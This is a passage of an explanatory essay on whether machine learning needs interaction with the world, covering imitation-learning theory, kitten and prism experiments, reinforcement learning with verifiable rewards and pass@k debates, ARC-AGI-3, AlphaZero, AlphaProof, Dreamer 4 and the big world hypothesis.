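Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

### A smaller gap than theorists thought

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap in these bounds came from how earlier work measured error during training. For more than a decade, theorists had taken the bounds as a sign that imitation from recordings was fundamentally worse on long tasks. The earlier work counted each of the learner's choices as right or wrong. The 2024 paper analysed the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner more the less probability it gave to what the expert did.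 Developers use the same measure to train language models.

With n recorded runs, their guarantee limits the learner's shortfall to

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the highest total score a run can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate strategies the learner chooses among, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. T does not appear. If every step can earn one point, then R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

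The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first acts differently from how the expert would, both face the same situations with the same probabilities. The chance that they differ somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. If training makes that chance small, the learner seldom reaches unfamiliar situations.

The older bound is still correct. A program with ε = 0.001 departs from the expert in about 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs, so it hasn't learned the task very well. If ε were 0.00001, it would depart in only 1 per cent of runs, and T²ε would fall from 1,000 to 10. Foster, Block and Misra showed that recordings can bring ε this low without the number of recorded runs having to grow with T².

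This result holds when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert's strategy exactly, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern systems do. Under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on the guarantee for every task. Experts who vary their behaviour can be much harder to copy, but in the worst case this is equally true for interactive learners.

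Foster and colleagues also tested the theory by training programs to copy artificial experts. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the gap between copy and expert changed little or not at all with longer runs. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the gap did grow with length, apparently because longer sequences required a more complicated expert. The program that copied the walking expert could skip trial and error only because the expert had already learned from 500,000 steps of it in the simulator.

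Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues constructed a task in which one situation reveals the right strategy, but the expert already knows that strategy and never enters the situation. A learner that explores finds the clue almost at once, while one that only watches the expert never sees it. They admitted that such examples were "somewhat contrived", but they expected interaction to help with some practical problems. They left open whether it helps more when the learner cannot represent the expert's strategy exactly, as may well happen when the expert is human.

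### The kittens in the carousel

The best-known animal evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in darkness and put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other in a carrier, so the two saw nearly the same things. Held and Hein tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but their partners showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that vision develops properly only when an animal's own movements change what it sees.

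Held's explanation resembles the coin example. An animal that moves itself can learn how the commands it sends to its muscles change what it sees. An animal that is carried sees the same changes but has sent no commands to connect them with.

In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed it with the second. Since the same kitten's result depended on which eye was open, it is unlikely that the passengers had simply become afraid to move. Kittens that had only ridden could learn a simple visual skill once they were free to walk, though it took them longer.

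Other researchers found the original result hard to repeat. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passengers had been bored. They let some kittens that could not walk watch toy cars race on a track, and these kittens learned to tell the shallow side from the drop. Others that spent as much time in the light, but had nothing so interesting to watch, did not. Attention may therefore have mattered more than walking. But Walk's kittens could still move their heads and choose where to look, so they were not purely passive.

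Held's experiments on people also had a mixed reception. Adults who wore prisms that shifted their view sideways learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair, even when they controlled where it went. Several later studies of prism adaptation found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found adaptation without any movement. Together, the animal and human experiments suggest that acting often makes perceptual learning faster and more reliable, but they don't establish that acting is always necessary.

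### People who can hardly move

If intelligence depended on moving through the world, people who have been unable to do so since infancy should be severely impaired intellectually. Some do have trouble with specific skills. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* reports that children with physical disabilities often struggle to learn their way around a space, but many of these children also have brain damage, which independently contributes to the problem.

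The same review describes an experiment by Foreman and colleagues in which children aged four to six had to find objects in a large room. Some first explored it by walking freely, and others walked where an adult led them. Two more groups rode in a wheelchair, one as passengers and the other telling the adult where to go. The children who walked freely or gave directions did best. Choosing the route helped them learn the layout, but walking made no difference. Held's adults, by contrast, had to adjust their own movements to a distorted view, and steering a wheelchair didn't help with that.

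Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, offers a more direct test. Children with type 2 can usually sit but never walk. According to *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, reports often suggest that children with SMA have higher cognitive abilities than healthy children their age, although the paper describes two children with the severe type 1 who were cognitively impaired. *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* found that adults with SMA who had less physical ability tended to have better executive function, the skills involved in planning and self-control. The evidence is limited, since *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) found only nine studies that met its criteria in three decades of research.

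Research on people born without one or both hands also suggests that a lack of experience in performing actions has limited, specific effects. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* found that people born without hands recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as other people, although they could never have performed them. But in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020), people born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people or amputees when judging whether pictures showed left or right hands.

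These cases suggest that intelligence doesn't need a fully working body. They are much weaker evidence that it doesn't need interaction, because a child who cannot crawl can still look around, cry for attention, ask for a toy and see whether anyone brings it.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Researchers can train a program without any interaction, though nobody can raise a child that way. Pearl argued that systems built on statistics alone are "prevented from reasoning about actions, experiments and explanations". In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested whether a program could still learn to experiment by watching an expert do it.

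In one experiment, a program learned only by predicting an expert's recorded actions in a small artificial environment. The environment had five variables, A to E, linked by cause and effect in a pattern that changed every time. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as high as possible. In all of the program's training examples, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

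In the test, the program could act for itself, and D was now the strongest influence on E. The program carried out the experiments, discovered the new link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In another version with ten variables, the program received a cue about which five mattered. It learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had never come up in training.

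A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined which object would earn a reward, and the program could change objects with a "magic wand" to find out which feature it was. It learned this task much better if it also had to predict written explanations of each result, for example that shape had determined the reward. Explanations even helped when the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the recordings didn't show which feature mattered. Programs trained on these recordings with explanations about shape later chose objects by shape.

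The team also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could find the right feature even when that feature had never been the right one in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results do not contradict Pearl's hierarchy. The recordings contained the expert's interventions, and as Lampinen and colleagues put it, reading a scientific paper instead of writing it does not turn its results into mere observations. The program also still had to experiment in the test. It had learned a method by watching, and it used that method to find out things it could not have learned from any recording. Lampinen and colleagues also warned that their environments were very simple, and that learning by acting can be considerably more efficient.

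### Learning from one's own attempts

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training directly. One copy of a model was trained on correct worked solutions, while another learned by reinforcement from its own attempts. One task was a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5 to 15 per cent, while further training on worked solutions lowered it to 3.4 per cent. In a navigation task with a similar change of rules, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while further training on worked solutions lowered it to 1.3 per cent.

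Foster and colleagues' theorem concerns how well a learner matches an expert on the task it trained for, so it does not cover this case, where the rules change. The successful model had also trained on worked examples before learning from its own attempts. Without that training, reinforcement learning failed because the model did not give its answers in a usable form.

Only one of the two copies learned from its failures, so they differed in more than where their data came from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated these factors. It found that reinforcement learning made models forget less of what they already knew, and that the benefit came from training on the model's own answers rather than from seeing wrong ones. A model's own answers are ones it was already likely to give, so learning from them changes it less. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld,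 Damani and colleagues, 2026) obtained a similar benefit without any reward, by having a copy of the model that could see an expert's demonstration correct the attempts of a copy that could not.

In all of these machine experiments the learner acted inside software, and the causal hierarchy requires nothing more. In the mathematics, an intervention means replacing whatever normally determines a variable with a chosen value, and a program can do that to a number in memory as well as a hand can do it to a coin. DAgger needs situations that respond to the learner's actions, which a racing game supplied, and an expert to correct those actions. The proofs and experiments show that some knowledge depends on someone having acted and that some skills are easier to learn by trying, but not that the action must take place in the physical world. However, the learner finds out only about the environment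 it acted in, so forcing a simulated coin to land heads reveals only how the simulation works.

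## How far have machines got by learning from recorded human data?

Large language models are the biggest test so far of how much a machine can learn without acting. During pretraining a model learns only from recorded text, yet by the end it can write fluent prose, translate between languages and explain how a pump works. This shows that not every learner has to interact with something before it becomes capable.

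A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks up grammar, facts and some habits of reasoning from this single task, without being told what it needs to know, because they improve its predictions. Geography helps it predict what follows "The capital of France is", arithmetic helps with "17 + 26 =", and some idea of how glass behaves helps with "She dropped the glass and it".

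Those habits can be fairly elaborate. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer to a competition problem from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before any reinforcement learning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The model got a negative number, wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its third approach gave 73, which is correct. But the working contains two errors of 100 that cancel out, and Yue and colleagues picked the answer by hand from 2,048 attempts. The model had learned from text how people check their work, but not how to do it reliably.

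### Other people's experience

Human text contains many records that, like the notebook of coin tosses, let a reader learn about causes without acting. A programmer describes on a forum a command that failed, the error message and the change that fixed it. A medical journal reports which patients received a drug and what happened to them.

The success of pretraining therefore shows that a model can learn a great deal without acting in the world itself, but it doesn't show that the model could have done so if the people who produced its data had never acted either. Testing that would require training a model on text written by people who had never interacted with anything, which is impossible.

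The argument that AI must wait for real-world experiments applies less to learning from recorded data, because people have already run the experiments and a machine only has to read the results. But it gets only what people did and wrote down. Text contains little about how hard to grip an egg, and nothing about the outcome of an experiment that nobody has tried.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think that useful human data is running out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argued that developers had used, or soon would use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model. They gave no figures for this, or for their claim that progress from human data alone was slowing. They also argued that human data, however plentiful, can't include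 new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs, which by definition nobody has yet written down.

Silver and Sutton gave the example of a model trained to reason as people did in the past. With data from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and with data from 300 years ago, in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton wrote that without such contact with the real world, a model would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

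Their main example of the alternative was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then produced a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof is good evidence that interaction can extend what a machine learns from people, but it isn't evidence for real-world interaction, because a proof checker is an artificial environment.

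Silver and Sutton expected four things to distinguish agents that learn from experience. Two of them were long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and actions and observations that go beyond exchanging text with a user. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice. Agents could also operate computers, telescopes or laboratory equipment.

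Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. For example, an agent that wrote a cake recipe would be rewarded for how the cake tasted to people who ate it, rather than for an expert's guess from reading the recipe. Silver and Sutton thought that relying on experts' guesses limits performance, since an agent can't discover a strategy that its judges underrate. Finally, the agents would plan with a world model, which learns to predict the results of their actions, and might reason in ways quite unlike human language.

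The essay sets out a research programme, although the two men believed existing technology was already a good enough foundation for it. None of the four features requires a body, but some of the rewards they suggest, such as exam results and carbon dioxide levels, arrive only as fast as the world produces them.

### Goals, and learning in use

Sutton criticised language models more sharply in 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because the prediction doesn't influence the world. This is right about pretraining, but it fits less well once developers reward a model for results. A model rewarded for repairing a program has to change the program, and its changes determine whether the tests pass. Its goal therefore concerns something outside the model, although only within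 a software sandbox.

Sutton's other complaint is that language models stop learning when people start using them. "The weights [the model's parameters] never change", he said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Javed is his former student and the co-founder of their company, Oak Lab. Sutton thinks learning can never stop because of the big world hypothesis, the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent. He called language models an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, but put the use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", a figure not based on any measurement.

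Sutton also denied that animals learn from correct answers at all. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to pronounce it. The interviewers, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, replied that squirrels are wonderful at jumping out of trees but cannot prove theorems, and that people learn to do so at school. Lin added that school passes on 10,000 years of knowledge much faster than experience could. Sutton and Javed largely accepted this. Javed said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards.

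Huang's main reply was that chatbots do learn in use, through the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, Chinchilla learned from worked examples this way, without any change to its parameters. Javed agreed that context changes the model's state but didn't think this was enough. But Silver and Sutton had defined reinforcement learning, in a footnote to their essay, as adapting to experience by any means, including in context. By that definition, a model that tries a command, reads the error message and tries something else is learning.

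The remaining complaint is that this learning disappears at the end of a session unless software saves notes for the next one, and notes are a poor substitute for years of practice. Some companies do update a model's parameters with data from its use. Huang mentioned the code-completion model of Cursor, a programming tool, and Javed accepted it as an example of continual learning, though an inefficient one. As he understood it, the company collects data from a great many users before making one update, so nobody can teach their own copy something specific.

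Training uses large batches because updating a whole network on one new example damages what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable". He would give every parameter its own learning speed, so that most hardly change when a new example comes in. He would also keep adding new units with random settings, so that training can select the useful ones. Sutton and Javed hope to combine these ideas in the next couple of years, and they think a model would have to train this way from the start. For now this is still a plan, at least for systems as large as today's language models.

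### What trial and error adds

Developers already train language models by trial and error between pretraining and release. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or coding tasks with tests to pass.

GRPO, a widely used version, compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores, which here is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these values.

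In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero from a pretrained one without any worked solutions, rewarding it only for correct answers and for laying them out in the right format. During this training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work. For the version released as DeepSeek-R1, the company added some worked examples, partly to make the answers easier to read.

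### Does practice create abilities or sharpen them?

Yue and colleagues suspected that training of this kind teaches models little new. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt therefore has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@256 gives an idea of how many it can solve at all.

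The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on difficult competition problems as GRPO training went on. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

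Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable, but it solved slightly fewer problems overall. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. The original model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have produced them itself. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training the model to copy worked solutions from a stronger model increased the share of problems it solved, however many attempts it was given.

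They gave a plausible reason for the difference from Go, where programs have discovered new strategies by trial and error. A language model chooses among so many possible sentences that it would almost never earn a reward if it started without pretraining. Pretraining steers it towards sensible attempts, but also away from unfamiliar ones.

The evidence that the models lost ability is weaker than the evidence that they gained little. Yue and colleagues tried six algorithms, and three of them raised pass@256 very slightly on the new problems. The printed sum with the cancelling errors also shows that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. But the researchers found the same pattern in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

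Researchers at Nvidia disagreed. In ProRL (2025), they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed that both sides were describing part of the same process. Early in training, the model mostly samples moves that are already probable, so these become more probable, while a better but rare move is hardly ever sampled. Once the probable moves are close to their maximum probability, they gain more slowly, and a rare move that does get sampled can start to catch up.

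Longer training doesn't always help, though. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a similar 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the same 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. They attribute this to the model practising mostly on problems it could already solve. If it solves a problem even once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it in 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. The practice only makes the model's answers more alike, so it uses rarer approaches less, including ones that other problems need.

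Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so pass@256 fell overall. When they trained the model mainly on problems it was still failing, pass@256 no longer fell. It rose above the original model's score by at most 0.4 points on three of the four test sets. It rose by 10 points on the 2025 AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain was three more solved.

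Practising on problems that are too hard presents a difficulty of its own. If all eight attempts fail, their average is zero, every attempt gets a score of zero, and GRPO learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by having a teacher supply worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, and then continuing with reinforcement learning. Over three such rounds, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because of the teacher, this is evidence for combining practice with instruction and not for practice alone. (Chen and colleagues used a scoring rule that penalises wrong answers even when all eight are wrong, so their model could learn from complete failure.)

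The main weakness of all these studies is that nobody knows exactly what data the models were pretrained on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Xiang Yue, 2025) avoided this by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent, provided that it used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve.

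Zhang and colleagues also varied how often a particular setting, such as a school rather than a zoo, appeared in the models' pretraining data. Reinforcement learning could carry a model's skills over to a setting that made up 1 per cent of that data, but not to one that made up 0.1 per cent or less.

Studies of how models combine skills have produced mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after practising two mathematical skills separately, models often solved more than 69 per cent of problems on each, but usually failed when a problem required both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning enabled a model to progress from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if it had already seen two-part examples. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4 per cent of three-problem chains after practising on pairs of linked problems,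 compared with 40.3 per cent after practising on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that, on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, models could handle more numbers than they had practised on and solutions with a new structure.

Improving old skills can produce what looks like a new one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail all 256 tries and the problem will count as beyond its ability. If practice raises the figure for each step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the problem 36 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that practice on solvable steps lets a model build long chains of reasoning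 it didn't have before. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define the term, but users would clearly notice the difference.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' output but not how they represent errors in arithmetic. Both findings could be right, because they concern different things inside the model.

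In most of this work, the model submits one answer and receives one mark. Yue and colleagues suggested that this might be why so little new emerges, and that models may need many rounds of acting in an environment and observing how it responds.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn in this way. It puts the player into small games without explaining the rules or the aim, so the player has to try things and see what happens. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

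These scores depend partly on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the fairest basis for comparing models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the context window. How well a model learns in use evidently depends a good deal on how well it keeps track of what has already happened.

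If the model's parameters stayed fixed while it played, as they normally do in use, the result is strong evidence that a language model can learn how an unfamiliar environment works within its context. It is much weaker evidence of where that skill came from. Developers pretrain such models on recorded data and then train them by reinforcement learning, often in software environments, and testing only the finished model can't separate the effects of the two. To do that, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model with and without the reinforcement learning, or at least know which games it had practised on. The games are also artificial, so a high score, like a Go program's success, is little evidence of how well the model would do on real-world tasks.

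### A child's share of words

Language models need far more words than a child does. The organisers of BabyLM, an annual competition in training language models on small amounts of data, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 135,000 times as many words.

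Children have advantages besides interaction that may explain part of the gap. They see, hear and touch the things people talk about, and they start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Because of that head start, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares pretraining with evolution instead of with childhood. The model also learns much that no child does, including dozens of languages and the contents of medical textbooks.

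BabyLM offers a more direct test, since it normally limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer. In 2025 it added an interaction track, in which a small model could learn from a larger "teacher" model. Jonas Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write stories, which the teacher graded for readability, coherence and creativity. They reported that 1 million words of this practice improved its storytelling as much as 410 million words of predicting text. But the teacher had been trained on an enormous amount of text, and its grades passed some of what it had learned to the small model.

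Francesca Padovani and colleagues had less success when they pretrained a small model entirely on dialogue and then tried several ways of making it a better conversational partner. A standard form of reinforcement learning had mixed or harmful effects, while training on pairs of better and worse replies improved the model's results on the team's own dialogue test. The model still did worse than others on most of the competition's standard tests. In both studies the feedback was a judgement of the model's words, whereas children get feedback from what their words achieve, as when they ask for a drink and are given one.

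## Is interaction with an artificial world enough?

A program can act and get feedback on its actions entirely inside a computer, and some programs have become better than any person at chess and Go by learning within the game. Critics usually reply that such worlds are too small or too simple to produce general intelligence.

### AlphaZero and self-play

The best-known of these programs is DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) contrasts it with AlphaGo, which learned Go by studying games between people. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and learned each game by playing against itself.

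AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At first both are random. Before each move, the program uses the rules of the game to try about 800 continuations, going deeper into those that the network rates highly. This search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After the game, a training program adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search results and its estimates closer to the actual outcome, which improves later searches.

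Both sides use the same network, so the opponent is always about as good as the learner. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game and learn little, just as GRPO learns nothing when all eight attempts at a problem fail.

Silver and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero had trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games, and on Go for 13 days, playing 140 million. After about four hours of chess training, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a match of 1,000 games, the fully trained AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew the rest.

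AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. At an hour a game, one person playing without a break would need about 5,000 years. AlphaZero could play so many because the rules of chess are short and exact. Thousands of chips can simulate games at once, far faster than people play, and a simulated game is as accurate as one on a wooden board.

### Learning from a proof checker

Mathematics is a larger world than a chessboard. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by interacting with Lean, a program that reads proofs written as code and accepts a step only if it follows logically. AlphaProof receives a statement to prove and proposes a step. Lean either reports an error or shows what remains to be proved, and the process repeats until the proof is complete. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the system in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement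 learning* (2025).

Lean can check proofs, but it doesn't supply problems to practise on. The AlphaProof team therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof could practise trying to prove or disprove.

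AlphaProof relied on people more than AlphaZero did. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It started learning by trial and error only after this training.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns from trying to prove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each problem it solved, while contestants get two sessions of four and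 a half hours for all six.

### Practice inside a learned world

People wrote the rules of chess and Lean, but a program can also learn a model of its world from recordings and practise inside that model. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap showed this with Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). They tested whether it could find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. A player has to collect wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

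Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Its world model first learned to predict the next screen image from the previous images and the player's actions. The part of the system that chooses actions then learned to copy the players, and another part learned to recognise progress towards a goal, such as getting iron. Finally, the system practised inside the world model. It chose an action, the world model generated the next screen image, and reinforcement learning made successful choices more likely.

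The researchers then let Dreamer 4 play the actual game for the first time. In hour-long games, it made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time and found a diamond 0.7 per cent of the time. No earlier program had found a diamond without practising in the game itself. An earlier agent from OpenAI had done worse with about 100 times as much data.

The world model could learn most of what the controls do from only 100 hours of recordings that included the players' key presses and mouse movements. The rest of the video didn't need to include them. But the model's knowledge came from people who had played the game. If none of them had ever found iron, the recordings could not have shown what an iron pickaxe does. A learned model also contains errors, and an agent that practises inside it may learn tricks that work only because of those errors.

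### Does intelligence need a body?

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment, citing AlphaZero and other programs. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. They argue that a program can have all four without a body.

They use "motivation" to mean a goal and a way of telling which situations are better or worse for reaching it. In chess, the result of the game supplies this. Prediction needs only data, while understanding causes requires interaction with a world, though not necessarily a physical one. To learn from experience, an agent must tell good outcomes from bad ones and find ways to reach more of the good ones. Reinforcement learning provides a method for this. Everything except prediction therefore needs grounding, which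 doesn't require a body.

The argument for this conclusion depends mostly on accepting the four properties as a definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan argued that an agent with their four properties would satisfy five published definitions. In one of these, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, intelligence measures the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", but the four properties don't specify how wide. AlphaZero arguably has all four within a board game, since it has a goal, predicts results, finds out what its moves lead to and improves with experience, but few people would call it generally intelligent. If the range has to include kitchens and hospitals, a program that has learned only inside software may not qualify.

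The same choice of definition affects whether intelligence includes physical intuition, such as a sense of how hard to squeeze a sponge. Ma and Narayanan treat intelligence as mastery of an agent's own environment, so an agent whose environment is software doesn't need it. They think a program could in principle acquire physical intuition from images and sound, but concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way. This fits their view that AI will probably arise first in embodied machines.

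Another objection is that the real world contains more detail than a digital one can. Ma and Narayanan reply that a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal exactly if it samples the signal more than twice in every cycle of its highest frequency. A CD, for example, stores 44,100 samples a second, which covers all the frequencies people can hear. Digital recordings can therefore be good enough, but a simulator has the harder task of computing what an event would sound like when there is nothing to record.

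Ma and Narayanan's examples support their claim that AI doesn't need a body better than they support the idea that an artificial world is enough. Their imagined agent earns money from real customers on the live internet. They also list AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, among the systems that learned by trial and error in digital environments. But AlphaFold learned mainly from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, so it needed data from the physical world even though it didn't need a body.

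### A world bigger than the learner

The main theoretical objection to relying on artificial worlds comes from Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that an agent vastly smaller than its world can't observe everything that matters or learn the best action for every situation, so it must use approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

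Suppose a tiny learner can store only one number, its forecast of tomorrow's temperature in a town where the temperature is about 25 degrees for half the year and about 5 for the other half. If the learner can never change the number, it might use 15, which is always wrong by about 10 degrees. If it instead updates the number every evening to match that day's temperature, it will usually be wrong by only a degree or two. A larger learner could store the whole seasonal pattern and would gain less from the updates.

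Javed and Sutton think that no agent will ever be large enough to stop learning, partly because the world contains other agents. In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed gave the example of the world's two largest AI systems. If they are equally complex, neither can contain a complete model of the other.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis mathematically by treating the agent as part of its environment. Most reinforcement learning theory treats the two as separate, so a designer can in principle make the agent larger than its environment.

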